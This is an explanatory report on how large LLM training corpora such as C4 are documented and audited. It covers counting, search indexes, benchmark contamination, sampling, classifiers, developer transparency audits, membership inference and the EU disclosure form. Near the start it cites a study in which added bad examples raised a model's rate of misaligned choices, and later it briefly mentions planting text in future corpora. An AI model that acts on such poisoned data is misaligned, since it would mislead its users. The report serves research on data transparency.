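A reader with only a list of sources can conclude that a model trained on the corpus could have learned from them. If the list includes many news outlets, their known leanings roughly indicate which way the corpus's news leans.

The list does not show how large an effect to expect. Tice and colleagues added bad examples, all on one subject, that made up about 10,000 of every million tokens. These raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points, and only on questions the examples were written to cover. The Russian outlet RT supplied at most 230 of every million tokens in C4, spread over many subjects, which is little reason to expect a model trained on C4 to share RT's general outlook.

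RT could still matter on a subject that few other English-language sites cover, such as a minor dispute in a Russian region. A reader can search C4 for pages about the dispute and count how many came from RT or repeat its articles. If most do, it would be worth asking the model about the dispute in several ways and comparing its answers with those of a model trained without those pages.

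## How can a corpus too large to read be documented?

Reading C4 at one document a minute would take a full-time worker about 3,000 years. Researchers document large corpora by counting, searching, reading random samples, and using software classifiers to sort documents into categories. Counts and searches can cover every document, but only for features someone has thought of and can describe exactly. People who read a sample can notice things nobody was looking for, but they will probably miss anything rare. Classifiers can sort every document by meaning, but when a category is rare, the documents wrongly placed in it can outnumber those that belong there.

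### Counting over the whole corpus

*What's In My Big Data?* ran the same counts on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Six are C4, mC4-en (the English part of C4's multilingual version), OSCAR (another filtered copy of Common Crawl), the Pile, RedPajama and OpenWebText. The other four are two collections of academic papers, LAION-2B-en (image captions) and The Stack (program code).

Some of these counts need only a running tally. For example, tallying tokens by website shows that half of C4's websites supplied fewer than 964 tokens each, or about two documents of average length.

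Finding duplicates is harder, because a program has to compare each document with all the others, and holding C4 in memory would take over 800 gigabytes. The researchers instead gave each document a hash, a short code that is always the same for identical texts, and looked for repeated hashes. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how much of each corpus a developer would remove by keeping only one copy of each document.

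| Corpus | Documents | Documents with an identical copy | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 0% | 0% |
| OSCAR | 432 million | 38% | 34% |
| The Pile | 211 million | 66% | 35% |
| RedPajama | 930 million | 49% | 26% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 54% | 39% |

About half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, but removing the extra copies would shrink it by only a quarter. The Pile's creators repeated some sources on purpose. OSCAR's duplicates are mostly website boilerplate, including about 1.8 million copies of a notice that users must register before logging in.

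Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses near-duplicates. The researchers found some of those by looking for unusually common document lengths. Nearly 1 percent of the Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone cut a set of mathematics problems to that length.

Counting also turned up a lot of junk. The most common sequence of ten tokens in C4 is ten question marks, which occurs about 9 million times. To find out why, the researchers read 100 of the documents. In 68 the writer was being emphatic, 14 had unusual formatting, and 18 made no sense to the researchers. In LAION-2B-en, the most frequent "web address" is the word UNLIKELY, with 33,142 occurrences, probably because of a processing error.

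Some of the study's counts are probably too low. It reports that "the", the comma and the full stop each appear 4.29 billion times in C4, which is the largest number a 32-bit counter can hold.

To count personal data, the researchers searched for text that looks like email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They read up to 100 matches of each kind per corpus and reduced each total by the share of those matches that were wrong. For C4, they estimated 7.6 million email addresses, 19.7 million phone numbers and 800,000 IP addresses. Some of these belong to offices rather than people. The researchers could not estimate how many they had missed, and the method cannot find medical histories or home addresses, because neither has a standard format.

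### Searching for a phrase

A search engine for a corpus needs an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving its search range. One machine indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and counting the occurrences of a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

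*API Endpoint*, the instructions for infini-gram's public search service, lists indexes of C4 and of collections as large as 4.6 trillion tokens. The C4 index has 198 billion tokens when counted with Llama 2's tokenizer, close to the 200 billion implied by Meta's training figures.

A suffix array is several times as large as the text it indexes. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index that is less than half the size of the text, but searching it is slower. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. The corpora listed in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* add up to about 83 terabytes, including a Common Crawl release for each month from January to July 2025. Xu and colleagues estimate that all of Common Crawl is about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) and would take one machine 1,200 days to index.

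Both programs find only exact matches, and infini-gram mini also distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that also finds similar wording. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. Given "olympics gold medal", it first collects words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words similar to "gold", discards combinations that never occur, and does the same for "medal". Discarding these combinations early keeps their number manageable, and 95 percent of searches of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus took less than 0.3 seconds. The program compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

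### Test questions in the training text

Searching a corpus's text can reveal problems that a list of its sources cannot, such as benchmark contamination. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the reference answers to text-generation tests, and the results varied widely (first five rows below). They also searched for material from tests that don't involve writing, including QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question.

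| Test | Text they searched for | Share found in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| TIFU, short version | Brief summaries of Reddit posts | 24.88% |
| XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 15.49% |
| AMR-to-text | Sentences that a model must write from a diagram of their meaning | 10.43% |
| WikiBio | Biographies that a model must write from a table of facts | 3.72% |
| TIFU, long version | Longer summaries of Reddit posts | 1.87% |
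| QNLI | Sentences from Wikipedia | 53.6% |
| QNLI | Questions about those sentences | 1.8% |

Longer answers matched less often, as one would expect from a search for exact copies. A developer who saw Wikipedia near the top of C4's list of sources might suspect a problem with QNLI, but couldn't tell from the list that C4 contains half of its sentences and hardly any of its questions, or which items to leave out of the test.

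The result also depends on the definition of a match. *What's In My Big Data?* counted a test item only if all its parts appeared in the same document, and by that rule only about 0.1 percent of QNLI is in C4. A match under this stricter rule is better evidence that someone posted the test itself online, though a looser match still shows that a model may have seen some of the material before. Under the strict rule, 67 of the 82 tests had less than 5 percent of their items in any of four corpora. But RedPajama contained every item of COPA, a test of cause and effect, while C4 contained 0.6 percent of them.

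Xu and colleagues checked 24 newer and older tests, counting an item as contaminated if the corpus contained at least 80 percent of its 50-character stretches. They found 27.7 percent of their sampled MMLU questions in DCLM-baseline, a filtered corpus drawn from a decade of web crawls. Of all the contaminated items there, 83 percent appeared with the correct answer in its original format.

The highest reported figure, 40.1 percent for the reading test SQuAD, doesn't show that the corpus contained the test's questions or answers. For reading tests, the search covered only the passages, which in SQuAD come from Wikipedia.

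Contamination can also change a lot from one crawl to the next. Common Crawl's January 2025 release contained 2.7 percent of the SQuAD passages, and February's contained 33 percent. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share fell from 5.5 to 0.8 percent. A developer therefore needs to search the exact corpus used for training, though the search does not measure how much contamination raised a model's score.

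Exact search misses some of the test questions in a corpus. Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven tests and found 338 by exact matching. Their program flagged another 36, and they confirmed 29 of these by reading them. In 11 of the 29, the corpus had the same problem with different numbers. For example, one test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and a web page had the same puzzle with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. Neither search would reliably catch a completely reworded question, so the true number may be higher.

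### Reading a random sample

A random sample measures the frequency of common features accurately. If 10 percent of C4's documents were advertisements, a random sample of 100,000 documents would usually give an estimate between 9.8 and 10.2 percent, assuming readers could recognize an advertisement.

A random sample can miss rare features. Suppose readers go through 100,000 random documents and find none with a certain property. If a share *p* of the corpus has the property, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)^100,000, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.00003, or 0.003 percent. The readers can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.003 percent of the corpus has the property. In C4, that could still be about 11,000 documents.

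Ruling something out this way takes a lot of reading. At a minute per document, one person would need about ten months to read the sample. If only 1,000 documents in C4 had the property, a sample would need about 1.1 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Random samples also provide little information about individual websites. The average site in C4 has about two dozen documents, so it has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000 documents.

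Researchers are more likely to find problems in a corpus if they divide it into groups and sample each one separately. This matters most in multilingual corpora. Eight large languages make up over 63 percent of the sentences in mC4, C4's multilingual version, and their text is nearly all fine. A reader who sampled the corpus as a whole would probably conclude that its quality was good and overlook any problems in the smaller languages.

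### What volunteers found in multilingual corpora

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check a sample of up to 100 lines from each of 205 collections, each consisting of one language's share of one of five large web datasets. The volunteers marked text that was in the wrong language, was not language at all, or was a wrong translation.

In 87 of the 205 collections, less than half of the text was usable, and in 15 the volunteers found no correct sentences. By the same arithmetic as above, a collection with no correct sentences in a sample of 100 could still be up to 3 percent usable, but that would be of little use for training a model.

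In mC4, about 93 percent of sentences were correct when larger languages counted for more, but only 72 percent when every language counted equally. Much of the text labeled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. The language-identification program could recognize only some languages, and it labeled text in any other language as the one that looked most similar. In another dataset, JW300, 48 collections had sign-language codes but contained written text, mostly in English or Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues think the web pages probably had videos with sign-language interpreters.

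Many of these errors were easy to spot. People who did not speak a language repeated part of the audit on one dataset, and they agreed with proficient speakers about whether a line was correct 79 percent of the time. Some collections took less than two minutes to check, and the slowest took about two hours.

Fixing the errors automatically was much harder. Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language-identification program on the worst collections in one dataset. The typical share of correct text rose from 14 to 44 percent, but the program threw away more than three-quarters of the correct sentences. For Lingala, spoken in Central Africa, only about 3,000 of 22,000 sentences remained.

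Later projects have put more work into languages other than English. Idahl and colleagues describe one that trained a separate quality filter for each language, and another, HPLT 3.0, that labels multilingual web text by type, quality and the presence of personal information. The labels that Idahl and colleagues released cover English and 14 other European languages, but not African languages such as Wolof and Lingala, where the audit found some of its worst problems. For those languages, having someone read 100 lines is still a useful check that takes little effort.

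### Classifiers and rare categories

A classifier can examine every document, so it avoids the sampling problem. But in a large corpus, even a low error rate produces a huge number of mistakes.

As an invented example, suppose that one C4 document in 10,000 is a private medical letter, which makes 36,500 letters. A classifier recognizes 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It will flag about 32,850 letters and 3.65 million other documents, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents is a letter. In general:

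share of flagged documents that are correct = *ps* / [*ps* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

*p* is the share of documents in the category, *s* is the share of those documents that the classifier correctly flags, and *f* is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. For half of the flagged documents to be letters, *f* would have to be about 0.009 percent.

Subtracting the expected number of errors would not make the estimate reliable. If the classifier's error rate were 1.1 percent rather than 1 percent, it would wrongly flag another 365,000 documents, ten times the number of letters in the corpus.

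A developer cannot assume that a tool that is accurate on one corpus will be accurate on another. *What's In My Big Data?* used the same pattern to find phone numbers in C4 and LAION-2B-en. About 92 percent of the matches in C4 were right, but only 7 percent were in LAION-2B-en, where one false match was the reference number of a house for sale. Phone numbers are much rarer in LAION-2B-en's image captions, and other long numbers are common.

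The study's figures for toxic language are also hard to interpret. A list of offensive words flagged only 0.01 percent of C4's documents, because Google had already removed pages with many of the same words. A classifier flagged 5.75 percent. The difference probably comes partly from insults that use no banned word and partly from error.

In peS2o, one of the collections of academic papers, the word list flagged 17 percent of documents and the classifier flagged 9.6 percent. Academic papers are unlikely to be toxic that often. The classifier checked each sentence separately, and the researchers counted a document as toxic if it contained a single flagged sentence. If the classifier wrongly flagged one sentence in 2,000, it would flag nearly 10 percent of papers with 200 sentences each. Most C4 documents are far shorter, so the share of flagged documents is not a fair way to compare the two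 corpora.

### What newer corpora add to the problem

Newer corpora are often much larger. K2-V2's web portion has 6.4 billion documents, so even if a random sample of 100,000 contained none with a given property, the full portion could still contain 192,000 that have it.

They also contain more **synthetic text**, meaning text that a language model wrote for training, which may have no source website to list. A useful record would name the model, its instructions, and any document it started from. Some developers have models rephrase existing web pages. Readers then need the original website to trace the facts and the model's name to know what produced the wording. The model may also have picked up biases from its own training data, which the corpus's documentation does not cover.

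A developer can easily record all this while generating the text. Finding machine-written pages in an ordinary crawl afterwards would require a classifier, which would make the errors just described. Before ChatGPT existed, Dodge and colleagues already expected such pages to become more common.

Developers also change the mixture of text during training, so a single list for the whole corpus can mislead. Infini-gram has one index for the main pretraining text of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute model, and another for the finished 13-billion-parameter version. The second has about 35 billion more tokens, presumably from later stages of training. These are less than 1 percent of the total, but they include the text used to train the model to follow instructions. A search of the second index would not distinguish this text from the rest. Documentation should therefore give separate figures for each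 stage and record how often the model was trained on each source.

Deleted pages are a problem for corpora such as RefinedGAW, whose makers published web addresses but not the text. The Internet Archive can replace only some of the missing pages. Developers could publish a hash of each document alongside its address. Readers could then check whether a page that is still online has changed, though they could not recover a missing page from its hash.

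### Labels from language models

Language models can now do some of the reading. Idahl and colleagues produced their 18 labels for each document by having large commercial models label a set of documents according to an 8,000-word manual, then training small models to imitate them. They ran the largest of the small models on 3,936 processors and labeled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. At the speed they report for a newer processor, 100 such processors could label all of C4 in less than two days.

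The labels show differences that a list of domains would not. The model rated 21.4 percent of German documents extracted from PDF files as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4 percent of German documents in the web corpus FineWeb-2. In another corpus, Nemotron-CC, it detected advertising in the part that the corpus's own classifier had rated highest.

The main weakness is that Idahl and colleagues checked the labels against another language model rather than against people. On 3,000 documents, their largest model's agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect. If both models label confident writing as good reasoning, they will agree and both be wrong. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this risk and that such models are less reliable in some languages than in others. They have not yet tested whether choosing training text by these labels produces a better model.

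The gap between the PDF and web collections is probably too large for moderate labeling errors to explain. Counts of rare categories need more caution, but people can still use the labels to choose what to read. In the medical letters example, a reader would find one letter in about 110 flagged documents, compared with one in 10,000 random documents.

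## What is known about the sources of today's models?

The companies behind the most widely used models name broad kinds of sources, such as public web pages and licensed text, but not the specific websites. Some developers let anyone download a model but do not release its training text. These developers usually state how many tokens they used but say little about where the text came from. A few non-profit and university projects publish their whole corpora. Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model was trained on a particular book, but they cannot use the model to reconstruct a list of its sources.

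### An audit of 41 releases

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the pretraining documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, on 24 yes-or-no criteria. Most of the criteria were about data, and the rest were about topics such as computing power and training methods. The average score was 8.90, and the highest was 18. All 41 releases are downloadable, so the audit does not cover Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT.

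Islam and Zaman divided the releases into two groups. The 27 "open-weight" releases, whose developers published the model's parameters but little of what went into making it, scored an average of 5.19. The 14 "open-source" releases, whose developers also published training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it, averaged 16.07. Part of this gap follows from how the groups were defined, because several of the scoring criteria give points for publishing code and data.

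| What the developer disclosed | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Open-source releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Five largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject or kind of source | 0 | 3 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 |

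The sixth row is the criterion that Islam and Zaman call domain composition. Meeting it takes much less detail than a ranking of websites, since rough shares for news, social media, shopping sites and code would be enough. Only Olmo 3 and two versions of a model called K2 met it.

Models with published data fail these criteria because a developer has to state the answer, and publishing the text from which a reader could work it out does not count. To get the point for languages, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the text, give each share to two significant figures, and explain how it identified the languages. Olmo 3 scored zero in the last row even though anyone can download its corpus, presumably because its documentation does not name a particular outsider who has access.

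The same zero therefore means different things for Olmo 3 and for DeepSeek's models. A reader can measure how much of Olmo 3's corpus is in Spanish by running a language-identification program on it, but nobody outside DeepSeek can do that with the training data of DeepSeek's models.

ChatGPT extracted evidence from each developer's technical report and related official documents, then proposed a score for each criterion. One of the two researchers checked every score against the documents, and the other reviewed the results. The two checks were not independent because the second reviewer could see the earlier decisions, and Islam and Zaman give no error rate. A few wrong scores would hardly affect the gap between the groups, but they could matter for a criterion that only two or three releases met.

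Newer releases were often less well documented than older ones. In 24 comparisons between a release and the previous one in its family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. The audit may exaggerate this decline, because Islam and Zaman scored all the documentation available in 2026, and developers had more time to add documentation for older models. Islam and Zaman also gave no credit for an earlier description unless the developer had stated that it still applied.

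### How Meta stopped naming its sources

Meta's Llama models show what such a decline looks like. When Meta introduced the first one in February 2023, its researchers criticized other developers for vague descriptions such as "Books – 2TB". They named seven sources in *LLaMA* and gave each one's share of the training mix. Besides Common Crawl and C4, these were:

- GitHub, Wikipedia and books, with 4.5 percent each
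- the scientific archive arXiv, with 2.5 percent
- the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with 2 percent

They also disclosed that the model was trained on the Wikipedia and book text more than twice on average, and that some of the books came from Books3.

This was enough for other researchers to attempt a copy of the corpus, as they describe in *RedPajama* (2024), but they had to guess some details. For example, Meta had not given the cutoff for one of its quality filters, so the RedPajama team chose a cutoff that left about as much Common Crawl text as Meta had used.

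*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published five months after the first Llama, describes the model's training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" but does not name any of them. The developers removed some sites that held a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to "the most factual sources", but the paper does not identify either group. It does state that they used no data from Meta's own products, which is probably why Llama 2 earned a point for disclosure of user data.

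Meta described how it processed its data in much more detail for Llama 3.1, including its use of a program that could identify 176 languages. But it gave the training mix only by broad category. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the mix as roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. The "general knowledge" category could include Wikipedia, newspapers or Reddit in any proportion.

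In the audit, the three releases scored 10, 6 and 8 overall, and 2, 1 and 0 on the seven criteria about how the developer acquired its data. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta became less open about where its data came from, even though its total score rose because it disclosed more about processing and hardware.

According to *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens from publicly available online sources, more than ten times as much text as it used for the first Llama, but gave no breakdown of those sources.

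### What the largest companies disclose

Islam and Zaman took their criteria from an annual index of company transparency by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 criteria. Twelve criteria cover how a company acquired its data, and five cover the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. The counts below come from the published percentages.

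| Company | Model | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 | 0 |
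| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0 | 0 |

The averages were 31 percent for acquisition and 15 percent for properties, the lowest of any topic. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although newspapers have reported many licensing deals by other companies.

The average score across all 100 criteria fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This does not show that companies disclosed that much less, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the criteria and made others stricter, and only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The 2025 scores alone are more reliable than the comparison between years, and they show that most companies disclosed very little about their data.

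The companies have since released newer models, and the descriptions of their training data collected in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) are equally brief. OpenAI listed three kinds of data for GPT-5: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and people it pays to train its models. Google's list for Gemini 3 and Mistral's for its third series of models are similar, but both add synthetic data. OpenAI had been more specific about GPT-3, but *Chasing Shadows* (2025) notes that the company gave no breakdown for GPT-4 in 2023.

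All three companies therefore train on material from their own users. A ranking of websites would not include this material, and its share of the training text is unknown.

### Why companies keep their sources secret

**Copyright.** Wan and colleagues think that lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. A company that names its sources gives copyright holders evidence. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a court ruled that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, did not justify Anthropic's use of pirated books. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. The Pile went offline after criticism of Books3.

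This explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it, since copyright holders need the same information to enforce their rights. The summaries that EU law now requires are partly meant to help them do so. A developer can also avoid the problem by using only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, as Common Corpus does. The Common Pile, which replaced the Pile, has 8 terabytes of such text.

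Companies can also argue that their data is a trade secret. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for more disclosure, replies that the large developers all pretrain on much the same text because they all use whatever public text they can get. If so, their lists of top websites would be nearly identical, and publishing them would reveal no secrets. This is plausible for the crawled part of a corpus, but nobody can check it until the companies publish their lists.

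The reply is weaker when applied to the proportions of each source in the training data. Finding a good mixture can take many trial models, as it did for Olmo 3, and a competitor could skip that work by copying the proportions. But readers also need the proportions to know whose writing a model learned from, so a list of websites alone would be safer to publish but less informative.

According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information, though not specifically about data. A list of sources could in principle help someone who wanted to plant text in future models, although an attacker can already guess that it includes Wikipedia and other large public sites. Wan and colleagues point out that both companies publicly describe how they protect their models from theft, so the companies evidently consider some disclosure about security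 safe.

IBM received full marks, which shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But the three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, sell mainly to other businesses, which may want documentation before they buy. OpenAI or xAI might gain less from publishing it.

A company could also keep a full record without publishing it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-evident log of each source's origin, license and processing, and of who approved its use. Authorized auditors could inspect the log. This would address many of the objections about competition, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

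### Developers that publish their corpora

The main exceptions are projects with no comparable product to protect, including Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI; Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions; and Marin, an open project that began at Stanford. In the audit, Olmo's three releases scored 15, 17 and 17, Apertus scored 15, and both Marin releases scored 16.

Olmo 3, Apertus and the Marin models are well behind the strongest models. The first two date from 2025, and the larger Marin model has 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading companies. Islam and Zaman's audit scored documentation rather than ability, so it does not measure the gap.

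All 14 open-source releases received credit for disclosing whether they used customers' data, most of them probably by stating that they used none. OpenAI, Google and Mistral do use such data. A finding about how sources affect the answers of an open model such as Olmo may therefore not apply to a commercial one such as ChatGPT, even if both developers started from similar web pages.

### How membership inference scores a text

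Researchers who cannot see a corpus can look for traces of a text in the model's behavior. This is called membership inference. The simplest version relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it was trained on. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. These combine into a measure called perplexity:

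perplexity = exp[ −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens) ]

*L* is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the passage better, which is weak evidence that the passage was in the training data.

Perplexity is weak evidence of whether a model was trained on a passage. A model will predict a standard legal disclaimer well even if that copy was not in its training data. A well-written, unusual page may keep a high perplexity even after the model has trained on it, particularly if it appeared once among trillions of tokens. A variant of the perplexity test, called Min-K%, scores only the least predictable tokens, on the theory that a model will usually assign very low probability to a few words in a text it was not trained on.

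Neither perplexity nor Min-K% works well on a single text. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, tested both on scientific papers using Pythia, a model trained on the Pile. The Pile's makers had held some papers back from training, so the researchers knew which ones Pythia had seen. Given one paper from the training data and one from outside it, perplexity ranked them correctly 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the threshold was set to flag only 1 percent of unseen papers, perplexity caught 4.2 percent of the papers in the training data and Min-K% caught 3.8 percent.

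### From passages to a whole book

Niu and colleagues improve on this by splitting a long document into passages and combining the evidence from all of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute several scores for each passage, including perplexity and Min-K%, and combine them into one. The weights come from a small set of documents already known to be in or out of the training data.
2. Compare each passage with passages that the model has certainly not seen. If only one unseen passage in a thousand scores as high, the passage gets a *p*-value of about 0.001.
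3. Convert each *p*-value to cot(π*p*) and average the results over the book.
4. Compare the book's average with the averages for whole books that the model has not seen.

The third step gives a lot of weight to a few passages with very low *p*-values, which is useful because a model may have memorized only parts of a book. A *p*-value of 0.5 becomes 0, and a *p*-value of 0.001 becomes about 318. Suppose a book has 34 passages, one with a *p*-value of 0.001 and the rest with 0.5. The average of the converted values is about 9.4. If passages were independent, only about 3 percent of unseen books would score that high. The one unusual passage would have barely changed an average of the *p*-values themselves.

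This method caught only 15.6 percent of the scientific papers that were in the training data, about four times as many as perplexity did, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the papers that were not.

Niu and colleagues also applied the method to 165 books, using about 34 passages from each. They treated the 105 books published by 2021 as probable training data and the 60 published in 2023 as unseen. This test is less reliable than the one on papers because books from 2023 may mention newer events and use newer phrases, so a method could separate the two groups partly by date. A publisher who wants to test a model fairly needs unseen books that resemble the suspected ones in age, subject and style, and these can be hard to find.

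The method works better for a whole collection than for individual papers. When half of a group of 100 papers came from the training data, a test on the group detected a difference from unseen papers every time. But Niu and colleagues could identify fewer than 10 percent of the individual training papers when they allowed at most a tenth of the papers they named to be wrong. A scientific publisher could therefore have good evidence that a company used its journals without being able to prove it for most of the articles.

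The method is much better at detecting text that a model saw repeatedly late in training. In a model fine-tuned twice on the same medical questions and answers, it identified 53 percent of the records at the same 1 percent false-positive rate. Most web pages in a pretraining corpus are much harder to detect.

### Why these tests cannot produce a list of sources

Membership inference can support a suspicion that a model was trained on a particular text, but the tester must already have the text. The method therefore can't reveal sources that nobody thinks to test.

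Testing every website would not solve this. Suppose a company trained a model on one million of the 15 million websites in C4, and an outsider tested all 15 million with the accuracy that Niu and colleagues achieved on papers. The test would correctly flag 156,000 sites, wrongly flag 140,000 others, and miss 844,000. Nearly half of the flagged sites would be wrong, and most of the real sources would be missing.

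Even a correct result identifies only the text, not where the developer got it. A news agency's article may have come from any newspaper that printed it, or through a licensing deal. The result also doesn't show how much of the corpus came from that source. And the method needs the probability of every token in the text, which a company can decline to provide.

Another approach estimates the makeup of training data without starting from a suspected text. Developers build a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, by repeatedly merging the pair of fragments that occurs most often. The order of the merges gives clues about the text they used. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that the text used to build the first Llama's tokenizer was 23 percent books and 11 percent web pages. Meta had reported 4.5 percent books and 82 percent web pages for the model itself.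 The researchers suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix of text. If so, the method can give a misleading picture of a model's training data. It also identifies only broad categories of text.

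## What must developers disclose by law, and what have they published?

Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data on an official form. California requires a shorter summary from developers who offer generative AI to its residents. Neither law requires a company to state how much text came from each source. In August 2026, researchers in Dublin reviewed the first few dozen EU summaries they had found. None named the websites the company had crawled, although the form requires a list of them. By December the researchers had found 80 summaries, and most of the ones they had graded from the largest companies got Cs and Ds.

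### The EU form, part by part

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, even if the models are free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and instructions for filling it in. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training.

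| Part of the form | What the company must state | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact size and each source's share |
| Public datasets | The name and link of each large one, and a general description of the rest | The websites inside them |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it |
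| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names | The other 90 percent |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | How much |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models wrote it | How much |
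| Other sources | A description, for example of digitized books or human feedback | How much |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | How it selected text for quality |

The size bands are so wide that the middle one includes both C4, with 156 billion tokens, and Common Corpus, which is more than ten times as large. The European Commission left out the proportions of each source to protect trade secrets.

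A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the company used. Wikipedia and books each made up 4.5 percent of the first Llama's training mix, but only because Meta trained the model on them more than twice. Counted once, each makes up roughly 2 percent of the text. If all of Llama's sources count as public datasets, Meta would not have had to name Wikipedia or Books3 under this threshold.

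The form requires even less detail about licensed data. A company that licensed a newspaper's entire archive would tick "yes" and "text". The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the deal because they signed it. That may satisfy the newspaper, but other readers of the form cannot tell whose journalism the model was trained on.

The rules on synthetic data are stricter. If an unreleased model generated the text, the company must describe that model, including its training data if this is known and rights holders need the information. Otherwise a company could train a private model on scraped books, use it to generate new text, and report only the new text.

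### One and a half million website names

A company that crawls the web must rank the domain names by how much content it took from each, then list the top 10 percent. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

The main rule would require a developer to list about 1.5 million of C4's 15 million websites. The list would include Simon Willison's blog, ranked 106,649th, and the note-taking site zettelkasten.de, ranked 718,385th. The token counts of those two sites and of the top thousand imply that the 718,385 largest sites alone hold at least a third of C4's text. A small company would have to list only the top 1,000 sites, which hold 8 percent of the text. That shorter list would include the extremist site VDARE, ranked 993rd, but not Stormfront.

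The long list would help website owners check whether a company scraped their pages, but it would be much less useful for judging whose writing a model learned from, because it doesn't give each site's share of the text. Google Patents supplied more than 20,000 times as much of C4 as zettelkasten.de did, but each would appear only as one name among 1.5 million.

It can also be unclear from the names what a site is, because the form requires only the last two parts of a web address, as in "example.com". C4's largest source, patents.google.com, would appear as google.com, and a reader might not guess that the text was patents. All the blogs hosted at wordpress.com would appear as one name.

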